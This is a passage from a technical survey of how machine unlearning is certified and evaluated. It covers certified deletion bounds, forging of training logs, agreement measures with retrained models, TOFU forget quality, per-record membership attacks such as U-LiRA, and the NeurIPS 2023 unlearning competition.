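An update can bring the weights close to those of a retrained model and still reveal which record was deleted. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each record has its own weight, which is zero unless that record was in the training data. An update that shrinks the deleted record's weight to a tiny value leaves the model very close to the retrained one, but the nonzero weight still shows that the record was used in training. Certified methods therefore add enough random noise to hide any difference that their bound allows.

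#### A Newton step for linear models

Guo and colleagues do this for linear models with a convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and a penalty λ on large weights. To delete a record, they change the original weights w* to

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient at w*, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retain set. This update, called a Newton step, treats the loss around w* as a quadratic bowl and jumps to the bottom. In least-squares regression the loss really is quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the retrained model and needs no noise.

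In logistic regression the step slightly misses the minimum, which leaves a small gradient on the retain set. With n training records and inputs of length at most 1, this gradient has length at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)). The bound shrinks with more data, but reducing the penalty λ tenfold makes it a hundred times larger. The gradient's direction could still identify the deleted record. To hide this direction, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss when they first train the model, so a company cannot certify deletions from a model it has already trained without this term. The bound on the gradient also grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so a fixed amount of noise can hide only a limited number of them.

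#### Noisy fine-tuning

The loss of a deep network has no single lowest point to jump to. Koloskova and colleagues use a procedure that works with any loss and any way of training the original model:

1. Scale down the original weights if their length exceeds a limit C₀.
2. Take a training step on the retain set, with the length of the gradient capped at C₁, and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
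3. Repeat the noisy step T times.
4. Fine-tune on the retain set without noise until the accuracy recovers.

After the first step, an original and a retrained model can be at most 2C₀ apart. The cap on the gradients limits how far each later step can push them apart, and the noise gradually blurs the difference. With learning rate η, a sufficient noise variance per step is

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

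Spreading the noise over more steps reduces the noise needed per step, up to T = C₀/(ηC₁). Beyond that, the possible drift from the gradients outweighs the benefit. The final fine-tuning uses only the retain set, so it does not weaken the guarantee, by the post-processing property. The reference is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, so this is a certificate with a free reference.

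Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 weights, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise reduced the accuracy to almost zero, but fine-tuning restored it faster than training from scratch. Reaching 40% accuracy took 10 passes over the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and reaching 50% took 23, compared with 30. They also tried a larger network whose early layers came from public data, so only the last few layers had to unlearn. Reaching 60% on CIFAR-100 then took 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. The advantage over retraining shrinks as the target accuracy rises, and they expect the noise to be a bigger obstacle in models with very many weights.

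Differentially private training is an alternative that needs no update, because the original model never depends much on any single record. But the noise has to grow with the number of records that people may later delete. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, models trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

#### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

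Mu and Klabjan train for T steps, save the weights K steps before the end and add Gaussian noise to the final weights. To delete records, they return to the saved weights, take K steps on the retain set and add noise again. The reference is the same training algorithm, including its noise, run on the retain set. For m deleted records out of n, the noise needs a standard deviation of

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

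with h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1)(1 + ηL)^K

Here G is a limit on the length of any record's gradient, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. The proof also assumes that every training step uses the whole data set and that the learning rate is small enough. Rewinding to the start makes h(K) zero, and the method becomes ordinary retraining without noise.

Koloskova and colleagues object that the noise grows exponentially with L, and the formula confirms this. With 100 training steps, ηL = 0.1 and 1% of the data deleted, h is about 15,100 without rewinding and about 8,600 after rewinding 90 steps, so redoing nine-tenths of the training would reduce the required noise by less than half. The bound covers the worst case, and real training runs may stay much closer together. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan trained on batches rather than the whole data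 set and estimated L and G from samples, so the proof does not strictly cover those models.

### Picking out the unlearned model

Certified methods accept some small ε. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, propose a stricter standard, computational unlearning, which they define through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a training set and receives the original model, along with full descriptions of the training and unlearning algorithms.
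2. The attacker chooses a forget set.
3. The challenger produces one unlearned and one retrained model and presents them in random order.
4. The attacker guesses which is which.

A method passes if no attacker with realistic computing power can win noticeably more than half the time. The attacker can read the weights in one version of the game and can only query the models in another.

Brimhall and colleagues played the game with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using three methods without guarantees and one certified method. One test compared each model's outputs on slightly altered forget-set images with the original model's, since unlearned models tended to stay closer to the original than retrained models did. The other used membership inference scores. Several methods had pushed these scores below those of a retrained model, so the attacker could use low scores to identify unlearned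 models. Over 128 trials with random forget sets, the attacker won more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size. The attacker always won when the forget set was a whole class.

Brimhall and colleagues also prove that if training is random, no deterministic unlearning method can meet the standard. The attacker runs the method on the original model and checks which of the two models matches the result. If training is deterministic, a method can meet the standard only by producing exactly the retrained model. Differential privacy could in principle meet it for attackers who only query the model, but they show that the necessary settings would make the model no more useful than an untrained one.

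Failing this game does not prove that a model retains traces of the forget set, because the attacker has the original model, and an unlearned model may resemble it for harmless reasons. With SISA, for example, deleting one photo leaves 19 of the company's 20 shard models as exact copies of the originals, while a full retraining with new random choices would change all 20. An attacker who compares the shards will win every time, even though SISA's results have the same distribution as retraining. Guo and colleagues' Newton step also fails, because it makes no random choices during deletion, but its (ε, δ) guarantee still holds. The game does not measure how much of the difference between the models comes from the deleted records.

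### The same weights from different data

All these standards concern procedures and the models they tend to produce. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that it is impossible in principle to tell whether a model has forgotten a record by inspecting one set of weights. A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with one weight, a batch with gradients 3 and 1 moves the weight by the same amount as a batch with gradients 2 and 2. If only the first batch contains the deleted record, training on the second instead would produce the same weight without using that record.

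Thudi and colleagues call such replacements forging. They prove that, under realistic assumptions, batches with almost the same effect exist for ordinary training, and they find such batches for standard models and data sets. If a company can replace every batch that contains the deleted record, training without that record could have produced the model's current weights. Under a definition that requires only that the weights could have come from training on the retain set, the company could leave the model unchanged and declare the record forgotten.

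This argument rules out definitions based on a single set of weights, but not the (ε, δ) definition, which compares how often unlearning and retraining produce the same weights. Showing that retraining could produce certain weights is therefore not enough to meet it. The company also can't use the forged batches to get a reference without retraining, because it needs to know the deleted record to choose them.

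Forging makes it hard to check that a company has followed the procedure it claims. A training log normally lists the batches and the weights after each step, so an auditor can repeat the steps. The company could take the log of its original training run, replace only the batches that contain the deleted record, and pass the check without retraining. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even certified methods need outside scrutiny of the algorithm that ran. They suggest verifiable computation, in which the company supplies a proof that it carried out a specified calculation.

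*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) makes the related objection that outsiders generally cannot audit definitions based on an unknown retrained model. It proposes a condition of statistical independence that outsiders can check from data, and proves that this condition implies approximate unlearning if the model also remains useful enough.

Some models are simple enough that the deletion procedure itself guarantees the same result as retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built classifiers from fixed, hand-designed image features and a final layer that depends on the training data only through stored sums. They deleted a record by subtracting its share from these sums, as Cao and Yang did with counts, then recomputed the layer and rechecked any later choices that might have changed. The result matched retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests they tested,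 apart from rounding errors. The classifier reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Replacing the hand-designed features with those of a large pretrained network raised this to 98%, but the guarantee did not cover the data used to train that network.

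## Measuring agreement with a retrained model's predictions

Few deep networks come with a proven (ε, δ) bound, so evaluators usually train some models and compare them. The formal standard concerns the distribution of weights, but nobody can train enough models to estimate a distribution over the millions or billions of weights in a large network. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) therefore compare outputs in *Attribute-to-Delete*. This tests functional equivalence, a weaker requirement that does not show what information the weights still hold.

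### Why distances between weights say little

An evaluator could still measure how far one unlearned model's weights lie from those of one retrained model. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, did this for a network that they fine-tuned from a public pretrained checkpoint on CIFAR-100, with all five classes of trees as the forget set. Their measure, averaged over the layers, is

‖W − W_R‖ / ‖W_R − W₀‖

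Here W₀ is the pretrained weights, W_R the weights of a retrained reference model, and W the weights of the model under test. Two other retrained models, which saw the same data in a different order, had errors of 0.72 and 0.73. The original model's error was only slightly higher, at 0.75, even though it recognises practically every tree in its training data and the retrained models recognise none.

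These numbers apply only to runs that share a pretrained checkpoint. When Tang and colleagues trained from scratch, the original model's error of 1.58 fell between those of the two additional retrained models, 1.54 and 1.67.

*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with face recognition. The researchers used six unlearning methods to remove individual people from a small network, and repeated the experiment ten times. The average weight distance to the retrained model was between 31.5 and 32.3 for every method. But on new photos of the removed people, some methods matched the retrained model's accuracy exactly, while one method's accuracy was 89 percentage points higher.

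### Comparing one pair of models

The weakest measure of agreement is the gap between the two models' accuracies. Tang and colleagues combine three gaps in a "tug-of-war" score:

ToW = (1 − |Δ_F|) · (1 − |Δ_R|) · (1 − |Δ_T|)

The three differences are in accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test data, and a score of 1 means that all three accuracies match the retrained model's. A method can score close to 1 despite a large error on a small part of the retain set. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues deleted half of the training images in each tree class. Their method scored 0.97, and its accuracy on the deleted half was 72.1%, close to the retrained model's 70.6%. But the method also reduced accuracy on the retained half from nearly 100% to 72.4%. Those images make up only 2.6% of the retain set, so accuracy on the whole retain set was less than one percentage point below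 the retrained model's.

To see what stronger measures add, suppose the company tests three classifiers on five photos of cats and dogs. The table gives the probability each classifier assigns to "cat" for each photo. A classifier predicts "cat" if this probability is above 0.5.

| Photo | True label | Retrained | Unlearned A | Unlearned B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Cat | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
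| 3 | Cat | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Dog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each classifier gets four photos right, so both accuracy gaps are zero. But A gets photo 2 wrong and the retrained classifier gets photo 3 wrong. Counting the photos on which two classifiers give the same answer reveals this. For m inputs, the share of identical predictions is

(1/m) Σ 1[ŷ_U(xᵢ) = ŷ_R(xᵢ)]

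where ŷ_U and ŷ_R are the unlearned and retrained models' answers, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is Cao and Yang's original measure of completeness. It is 60% for A and 100% for B.

B's perfect score doesn't reflect its confidence, which is much lower than the retrained classifier's on four of the five photos. An evaluator can account for confidence by comparing the probabilities p_U(c) and p_R(c) that the models give to each class c. A common measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p_U(c) − p_R(c)|, averaged over the inputs. It is 0.16 for A and 0.20 for B, so B is the worse match by this measure.

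Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_U(c) · log(p_U(c)/p_R(c)). It becomes very large when the unlearned model assigns substantial probability to a class whose probability under the retrained model is close to zero. This mattered when Tang and colleagues deleted all the tree classes. One version of their method came within 0.12 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, but its KL divergence there was 7.15, the largest of the six methods they compared. Another version had a divergence of 5.29.

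Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use the mean squared prediction distance:

d(θ_U, θ_R) = (1/m) Σ ‖f(θ_U, xᵢ) − f(θ_R, xᵢ)‖²

The prediction f can be a list of class probabilities or a single number, so the measure also works for regression. Unlearning counts as successful if d is below a chosen tolerance. Squaring gives more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones. With both class probabilities included, d is 0.128 for A and 0.104 for B, so B is again the better match. Neither ranking is correct in general, but an evaluator who worries about a few badly wrong predictions will prefer the squared distance.

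Two models can have the same loss but make different predictions. If the true value is 1.0, for example, a retrained model that predicts 0.8 and an unlearned model that predicts 1.2 have the same squared error. Polat and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distance between the two models' predictions alongside the losses.

All these measures use a single retrained model, and retraining is random. Suppose that retrained models' predictions for some photo have a variance of 0.04. The expected squared distance between the predictions of two independently retrained models is then 0.08. An unlearned model that always gave the retrained models' average prediction would have an expected squared distance of only 0.04 from a retrained model, so it would appear better than retraining itself.

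The choice of reference matters even more when a developer trains a model in stages. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that two models trained on the same two data sets in opposite orders diverge exponentially fast during unlearning by gradient ascent on the forget set. After enough steps, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model. The result covers methods that use only the forget set, and it assumes a single reference for both models. Retraining in each model's original order would give each its own reference.

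### Comparing many training runs

Georgiev and colleagues avoid depending on one retrained model by comparing distributions of predictions. Their measure, the KL divergence of margins (KLoM), uses a classifier's margin, which describes how strongly the classifier favours the correct class over the others. For a training algorithm A, an unlearning method U, training data D and a forget set S, the score of a record x is

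KLoM(x) = D_KL( mₓ(A(D∖S)) ‖ mₓ(U(A(D), S)) )

where mₓ is the margin on x, and each side stands for the distribution of that margin over many training runs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train 100 models on the retain set and record each one's margin on x.
2. Produce 100 unlearned models and record their margins on x.
3. Estimate the KL divergence between the two sets of margins. A score of zero means that the distributions match.
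4. Repeat this for records from the forget set, the retain set and held-out data, and report the 95th percentile of each group as well as the average, so that a few badly matched records remain visible.

KLoM measures a difference relative to the usual variation between retrained models. If the margins of the retrained and unlearned models were normally distributed with means μ_R and μ_U and the same standard deviation σ, the score would be (μ_R − μ_U)²/(2σ²). A shift of one standard deviation would score 0.5 and a shift of three would score 4.5. The same shift counts for less on a photo whose margin varies a lot between retrained models. An unlearning method whose models always gave the average margin would score badly because their margins would have no spread. A method that turned every model into a random classifier would also score badly.

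KLoM still tests only part of the formal standard. It measures one record at a time, so it can miss differences that appear only in the answers to several records together. It also reduces a model's scores for all the classes to one number. A hundred runs give little information about events that occur once in a thousand runs, which the (ε, δ) definition also covers. The result applies only to the forget sets the evaluator tried. Georgiev and colleagues mention that one could replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which converts directly into an (ε, δ) bound on the margins.

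### Predicting what retraining would output

The same focus on outputs led Georgiev and colleagues to an unlearning method. Gradient ascent should stop when the loss on each deleted record reaches the level it would have under a retrained model, but nobody knows these levels without retraining, and different records reach them at different times. When Georgiev and colleagues tested SCRUB, a widely used method of this type, its predictions on many deleted records first approached those of the retrained models and then moved past them.

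They first assumed that the retrained model's outputs were available. Their procedure, oracle matching, fine-tunes the original model to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the retrained model's on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. It came close to the retrained models' predictions, even on images outside the sample, with less than 5% of the computation of retraining. Ordinary training on the retain set needed more than 60% of the computation of retraining to match oracle matching on the forget set. So a small further change to the original weights was enough to imitate retraining, at least for the forget sets they tried.

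In practice, nobody has the retrained outputs without retraining. Datamodel matching replaces them with estimates from a datamodel, a simple formula that predicts a model's output on an input x from the list of records in its training set. Georgiev and colleagues use a linear formula in which each training record i has a coefficient βᵢ(x), its estimated effect on the output for x. To estimate the effect of deleting the forget set S, they subtract its coefficients from the original model's output:

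h(x) = f(θ, x) − Σ_{i∈S} βᵢ(x)

Suppose the original classifier's score for "chair" on the company's mislabelled photo is 4.0. If the photo's coefficient is 5.5 and the ordinary cat photo's is −0.1, the target after deletion is 4.0 − 5.5 + 0.1 = −1.4. The method calculates a target like this for each record in the forget set and for some retained records, then fine-tunes the model towards those targets. Unlike gradient ascent, it can therefore leave a prediction unchanged if retraining would hardly change it.

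The company could also leave the weights unchanged and subtract the coefficients whenever someone queries the model. The outputs would be nearly right, but the company would still hold the original model and would have to estimate coefficients for every new input.

Georgiev and colleagues tested datamodel matching on CIFAR-10 and on a 17-class subset of ImageNet. Some forget sets were random and others consisted of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. The method reached KLoM scores close to those of full retraining and did not reduce accuracy on retained or held-out images. Many earlier methods scored worse than leaving the original model unchanged. An image's coefficient for its own label corresponds to its memorisation score, and these scores alone were enough for random forget sets. For sets of similar images, the method also had to account for the images' effects on one another.

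The match was weaker for a small share of the retained and held-out images. The differences were largest on the retain set, where the authors suspect that fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting.

The low figure for computation also excludes estimating the coefficients. For the main results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the data. They found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning. A faster approximation called TRAK, with a thousandth of the computation, gave worse results but still beat the earlier methods. A company can reuse the coefficients for later requests, but they may no longer fit the model after many updates. The experiments covered only single requests and classifiers with few classes. Extending the method to language models would take a lot of computation because it has to estimate an effect for every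 possible output.

### Forget quality in language models

Training hundreds of large language models for one evaluation is impractical. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed a test that needs only one retrained model. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a pretrained language model on all of them. The forget set contains the questions about 2, 10 or 20 authors. For the reference, they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute compared with pretraining.

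For every question q in the forget set, they calculate a truth ratio:

R = [average over wrong answers a of P(a|q)^(1/|a|)] / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is a paraphrase of the right answer, the average is over five wrong answers in a similar form, and |a| is the length of an answer in tokens. The exponent keeps long answers from seeming unlikely just because of their length. A model that has learned the right answer usually has a low ratio. Using a paraphrase can reveal that a model still favours the right answer even if it no longer repeats the exact training text.

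The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. For each value r, it takes the share of questions with a ratio of at most r in each model, and it finds the largest difference between these shares, D. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. For N questions it is approximately

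p ≈ 2 · exp(−N · D²)

as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) also notes. Some researchers treat the result as a pass mark. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a p-value above 0.05 as successful unlearning, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a higher value as a sign of "more complete forgetting".

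But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and the test is unlikely to find one when the forget set is small. The table compares the p-value for a fixed difference of D = 0.15 with results Maini and colleagues report for two models without any unlearning.

| Deleted authors | Questions | p if D = 0.15 | p for the original model | p for the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
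| 2 | 40 | 0.81 | 0.0005 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.022 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.030 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.003 |

Forget quality is not comparable between forget sets of different sizes, because the same difference can pass the test easily with 40 questions and fail it clearly with 400. With 40 questions, D can be as large as 0.30 before the p-value falls below 0.05.

A low p-value can also mislead. The pretrained model was never trained on the invented authors, so it cannot have kept information about the deleted ones. Yet it fails the test for the two larger forget sets, presumably because the retrained model learned from the remaining authors what answers about invented authors look like.

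The test also pools the truth ratios of all the questions, so D would stay the same if an unlearned model swapped the ratios of two questions, even though the model would match the retrained one on neither. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish can also get a high forget quality, because it may give similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers. This does not always happen, since a model with random weights failed the test in their check. They report forget quality together with a score for the model's usefulness on other questions. None of their four baseline methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 when deleting two authors, and on the larger forget sets the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

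### Two controls

To interpret the distance between an unlearned model and a retrained one, an evaluator needs to know how far apart retrained models normally are and how far the original model was from the retrained one.

For the first control, the evaluator retrains several times and compares the retrained models with one another. If they agree on 92% of test images, as in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, then an unlearned model that agrees with one of them on 92% matches it as closely as another retrained model would. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues compared models that they had fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data. The p-values for questions that neither model in a pair had seen were between 0.77 and 0.99.

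Unlearning results also vary between runs. Andreou and colleagues deleted a random 0.1% of their face photos, fewer than 20 images. One method's accuracy on the forget set was on average 55 points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 38 points over ten runs, so a single run could have given almost any result. Part of this spread comes from the forget set, which changed between runs and was so small that one photo shifted accuracy by more than five points.

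The second control is the original model with no update. Polat and colleagues prove that it can already be very close to the retrained model. Their result covers models whose loss, including any penalty on large weights, curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. It also assumes that no record's gradient is longer than G, and that moving the weights by some distance changes a prediction by at most L times that distance. When one of n records is deleted, the prediction then changes by at most

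2GL / (μn)

At the retrained model's weights, the gradient over the retain set is zero, and the gradient over the full data is nonzero only because of the deleted record. That record counts for 1/n of the average, which limits the full gradient's length to 2G/n. Because the loss curves by at least μ, the original weights are at most 2G/(μn) from the retrained ones, and multiplying by L bounds the change in the prediction. With G = L = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the prediction moves by at most 0.002.

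Deep networks do not meet these conditions, but the bound explains why the control matters for stable models. In Polat and colleagues' experiment on crystal structures, three updates left the loss on the deleted record close to its value in the original model. The median was 0.930 times the floor for fine-tuning on the retain set, 0.934 for a Newton-style update and 0.928 for training on random labels. Without the control, all three would look like successful approximations of retraining.

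A deep network can show the same effect when the forget set is random. Tang and colleagues deleted 2,500 random images from CIFAR-100. Without any update, the original model had a tug-of-war score of 0.73 when trained from scratch and 0.84 when fine-tuned from a pretrained checkpoint. One gradient-ascent method had the same two scores because it had barely changed the model. Memorised records make a more informative forget set because the original model has a low tug-of-war score on them.

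## Testing whether membership still leaks

An unlearned model can match retrained models closely on average and still reveal which records the company deleted. Membership tests look for this leakage by checking whether anyone can distinguish records the model never saw from records it trained on and then unlearned. After a perfect deletion, nobody could do better than guessing.

### One rule for every record

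The tests that need the least compute apply the same rule to every record. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls these population attacks. In a common version, the evaluator trains a simple classifier to distinguish the unlearned model's outputs on half of the forget set from its outputs on equally many unseen records. The evaluator then measures the classifier's accuracy on the other half of the forget set and on new unseen records. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

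Using the same probability cut-off for every record ignores how hard each record is. Suppose the unlearned classifier gives the mislabelled photo's label a probability of 0.1, ten times what a classifier that never saw the photo would give. That is a strong sign that the photo still influences the classifier, but any cut-off low enough to catch it also flags many easy photos that were never in the training data.

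The average also hides exposed individuals, as it does for ordinary membership attacks. If a method deletes 95% of the records perfectly and leaves the other 5% fully exposed, an attack that identifies every exposed record and guesses on the rest is right only 52.5% of the time.

### A separate test for each record

Hayes and colleagues therefore adapted the strong attack that Carlini and colleagues had built for ordinary membership inference. Their version, U-LiRA (unlearning likelihood ratio attack), works out what is normal for each record separately:

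1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the company's training procedure on random samples of similar data. Some samples contain the record and some do not.
2. The attacker runs the company's unlearning method on the shadow models that trained on the record, to delete it.
3. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p that the model gives to the record's label and converts it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the scores are closer to a normal distribution.
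4. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that unlearned the record, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and another to the scores from models that never saw it, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀².
5. The attacker computes the record's score s under the company's model and compares how likely it is under each distribution:

Λ = N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(s; μ₀, σ₀²)

If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the company's model once trained on the record. The second step is the main difference from Carlini and colleagues' attack, which compares unseen records with records that are still in the training data.

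Suppose the scores for one photo follow N(2, 1) in models that unlearned it and N(0, 1) in models that never saw it. The ratio is then Λ = exp(2s − 2). A score of 1 is equally likely either way, and an attacker who uses it as the threshold is right 84% of the time. To accuse fewer unseen photos wrongly, the attacker raises the threshold:

| False-positive rate | Threshold on s | True-positive rate |
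|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack catches the deleted photo in about 37% of unlearned models. For another photo in the same forget set, the means might differ by only 0.2, and the attack would then catch it in only 1.7% of models. These rates also put a lower bound on ε in the formal standard. With δ = 0, catching the photo in 37% of models at a false-positive rate of 1% requires an ε of at least 3.6, and catching it in 14% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 4.9.

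U-LiRA also detects methods that forget too much. If unlearning pushed the photo's scores down to N(−2, 1), the attack would work just as well, because such low scores would be unusual for a model not trained on the photo. A test that only checks for high confidence would miss this.

### How earlier methods fared

To test existing methods, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They applied each unlearning method to every network with 40 different forget sets, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Each forget set contained 200 random images from one class. For each of the 5,000 training images in that class, they had 128 shadow models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it. The second group had unlearned other images, so the attack could not succeed just by detecting that a model had undergone unlearning.

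Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both right more than 78% of the time. The population attack's accuracy fell below 55% for the two strongest methods, SCRUB and a method from Jia and colleagues that pushes many weights towards zero during fine-tuning. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so a population attack accuracy of 54%, for example, would correspond to 58% to 62% for U-LiRA.

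The effect also varied between images. Every method left some deleted images easier to identify than before unlearning. SCRUB and the sparsity method also increased leakage for more than half of the images in the retain set, and a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set increased it for nearly 70% of them. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training on the retain set causes more overfitting. One person's deletion request can therefore reduce the privacy of people who made no request.

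They found even less protection in a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 that they wrote for the test: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false answers. They then tried to make the model unlearn these three groups, one at a time. For the private facts and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher. For the random strings, it dropped sharply after two passes of unlearning, then rose again because the model's loss on them had risen above its loss on unseen strings.

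Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each string once its loss reached the level of unseen strings. The losses of many strings kept rising after that, probably because unlearning the remaining strings raised the model's loss on any random string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

#### When U-LiRA misses a trace

Low U-LiRA accuracy does not prove forgetting, because the attack assumes that scores are normally distributed and unlearning can produce other shapes. In an artificial example with two separate peaks, U-LiRA was right 58% of the time, while an attack that estimated the shape from the data was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 image, estimating the shape raised the accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

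Hayes and colleagues also report mostly accuracies and average membership probabilities, although Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. With 128 unseen models per image, nobody can directly measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% for a single image, so the attacker has to rely on the fitted curve where there is least data to check it.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still calls U-LiRA the strongest attack on individual records, and its evaluation took 1,280 models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) used three unlearned shadow models and three retrained ones, far too few to estimate a separate distribution for each record. Attacks that need less computation may be enough for comparing methods, because they generally gave a similar ranking in Hayes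 and colleagues' experiments. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this to measure relative improvements with simple attacks. However, a company cannot determine from a ranking how much its best method still leaks.

### Turning distinguishability into a score

The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in 2023, also tested records one at a time (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*). The 1,121 teams received a model trained to predict people's ages from photos of their faces. They had to remove the influence of some people's photos from the model in at most about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

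The organisers ran each method 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For every deleted photo, they computed the same kind of score as in U-LiRA, but did not fit normal distributions. They tried many simple rules for separating the unlearned from the retrained models. Some rules used a single threshold. Others used two and flagged scores between them, which helps when one distribution has a much sharper peak. Each rule gives an estimate of ε:

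ε̂ = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of unlearned models that the rule misses. The organisers kept the largest estimate for each photo, since a good method has to withstand the strongest attack. They then gave each photo points, halving the number for every additional 0.5 in ε̂, and averaged the points over the forget set. A photo with an estimate of 3.6, as in the example above, earns 1/128 as many points as one with an estimate below 0.5.

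The final score was this average multiplied by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to the retrained model's, on the retain set and on test data. The entry that forgot best had removed 99% of the weights before retraining the model, and its score fell the most at this step.

Several of the leading entries beat established methods, including SCRUB. Several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores, which confirmed that accuracy on the forget set is a poor substitute for a membership test. But the teams had tuned their entries to this score, while the older methods were often designed for other goals. On a second data set, of handwritten characters, only some of the leading entries stayed ahead after light tuning.

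The competition saved computation by starting all 512 unlearning runs from one original model. When Triantafillou and colleagues later repeated the evaluation with many original models, one leading method scored noticeably higher. That method added no noise of its own, so runs from a single original model had not shown the full range of its results. Other ways of reusing models left the ranking stable. Triantafillou and colleagues also warn that an evaluation that needs much more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning, unless its results carry over to new forget sets.

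### Making retraining score zero

An attack can appear to succeed on a model that never saw the deleted records. Suppose the attack flags easy photos and, by chance, 60% of the deleted records and 40% of the unseen test records are easy photos. The attack will flag those same percentages on a retrained model. The difference of 20 percentage points looks like leakage but comes entirely from how the records were divided.

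In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) designed a game that removes this bias. The final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2025). A challenger randomly divides the data into a retain set R, a forget set F and an unseen test set T the same size as F, trains a model on R and F, and then unlearns F. An attacker receives the unlearned model and records from either F or T, and guesses which set the records came from. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they guess F when the records come from F and how often they guess F when the records come from T, averaged over all possible divisions of the data.

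Nobody can run the game on every division, so Tu and colleagues use pairs in which F and T swap places. For the second half of the pair, the evaluator trains a new original model on R and T, unlearns T, and treats F as unseen. If Adv(F, T) is the rate at which the attack flags records from F minus the rate for T, the combined advantage is

½ · |Adv(F, T) + Adv(T, F)|

where the first set in each bracket is the one the model trained on and then unlearned. A retrained model depends only on R, so the swap does not change its distribution. If the attack flags a share a of F and a share b of T, the two terms are a − b and b − a, and they cancel exactly. In the example, the difference is 20 points before the swap and −20 points after it. This works for every attack, however biased, though real measurements still vary slightly by chance.

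Averaging the differences before and after the swap does not cancel a real trace. Suppose the trace left after unlearning raises the flagging rate by 20 points for whichever set the model trained on. The rates are then 80% for F and 40% for T before the swap, and 60% for both after it. The differences are 40 points and zero, which average to the 20 points that the trace added.

Two unrelated random divisions would not give a valid test. If a photo is in the forget set both times, an attack that always flags this photo gains an advantage without using any information from the model. Tu and colleagues prove that, for almost any two such divisions, some attack gets the maximum advantage against every method, including retraining.

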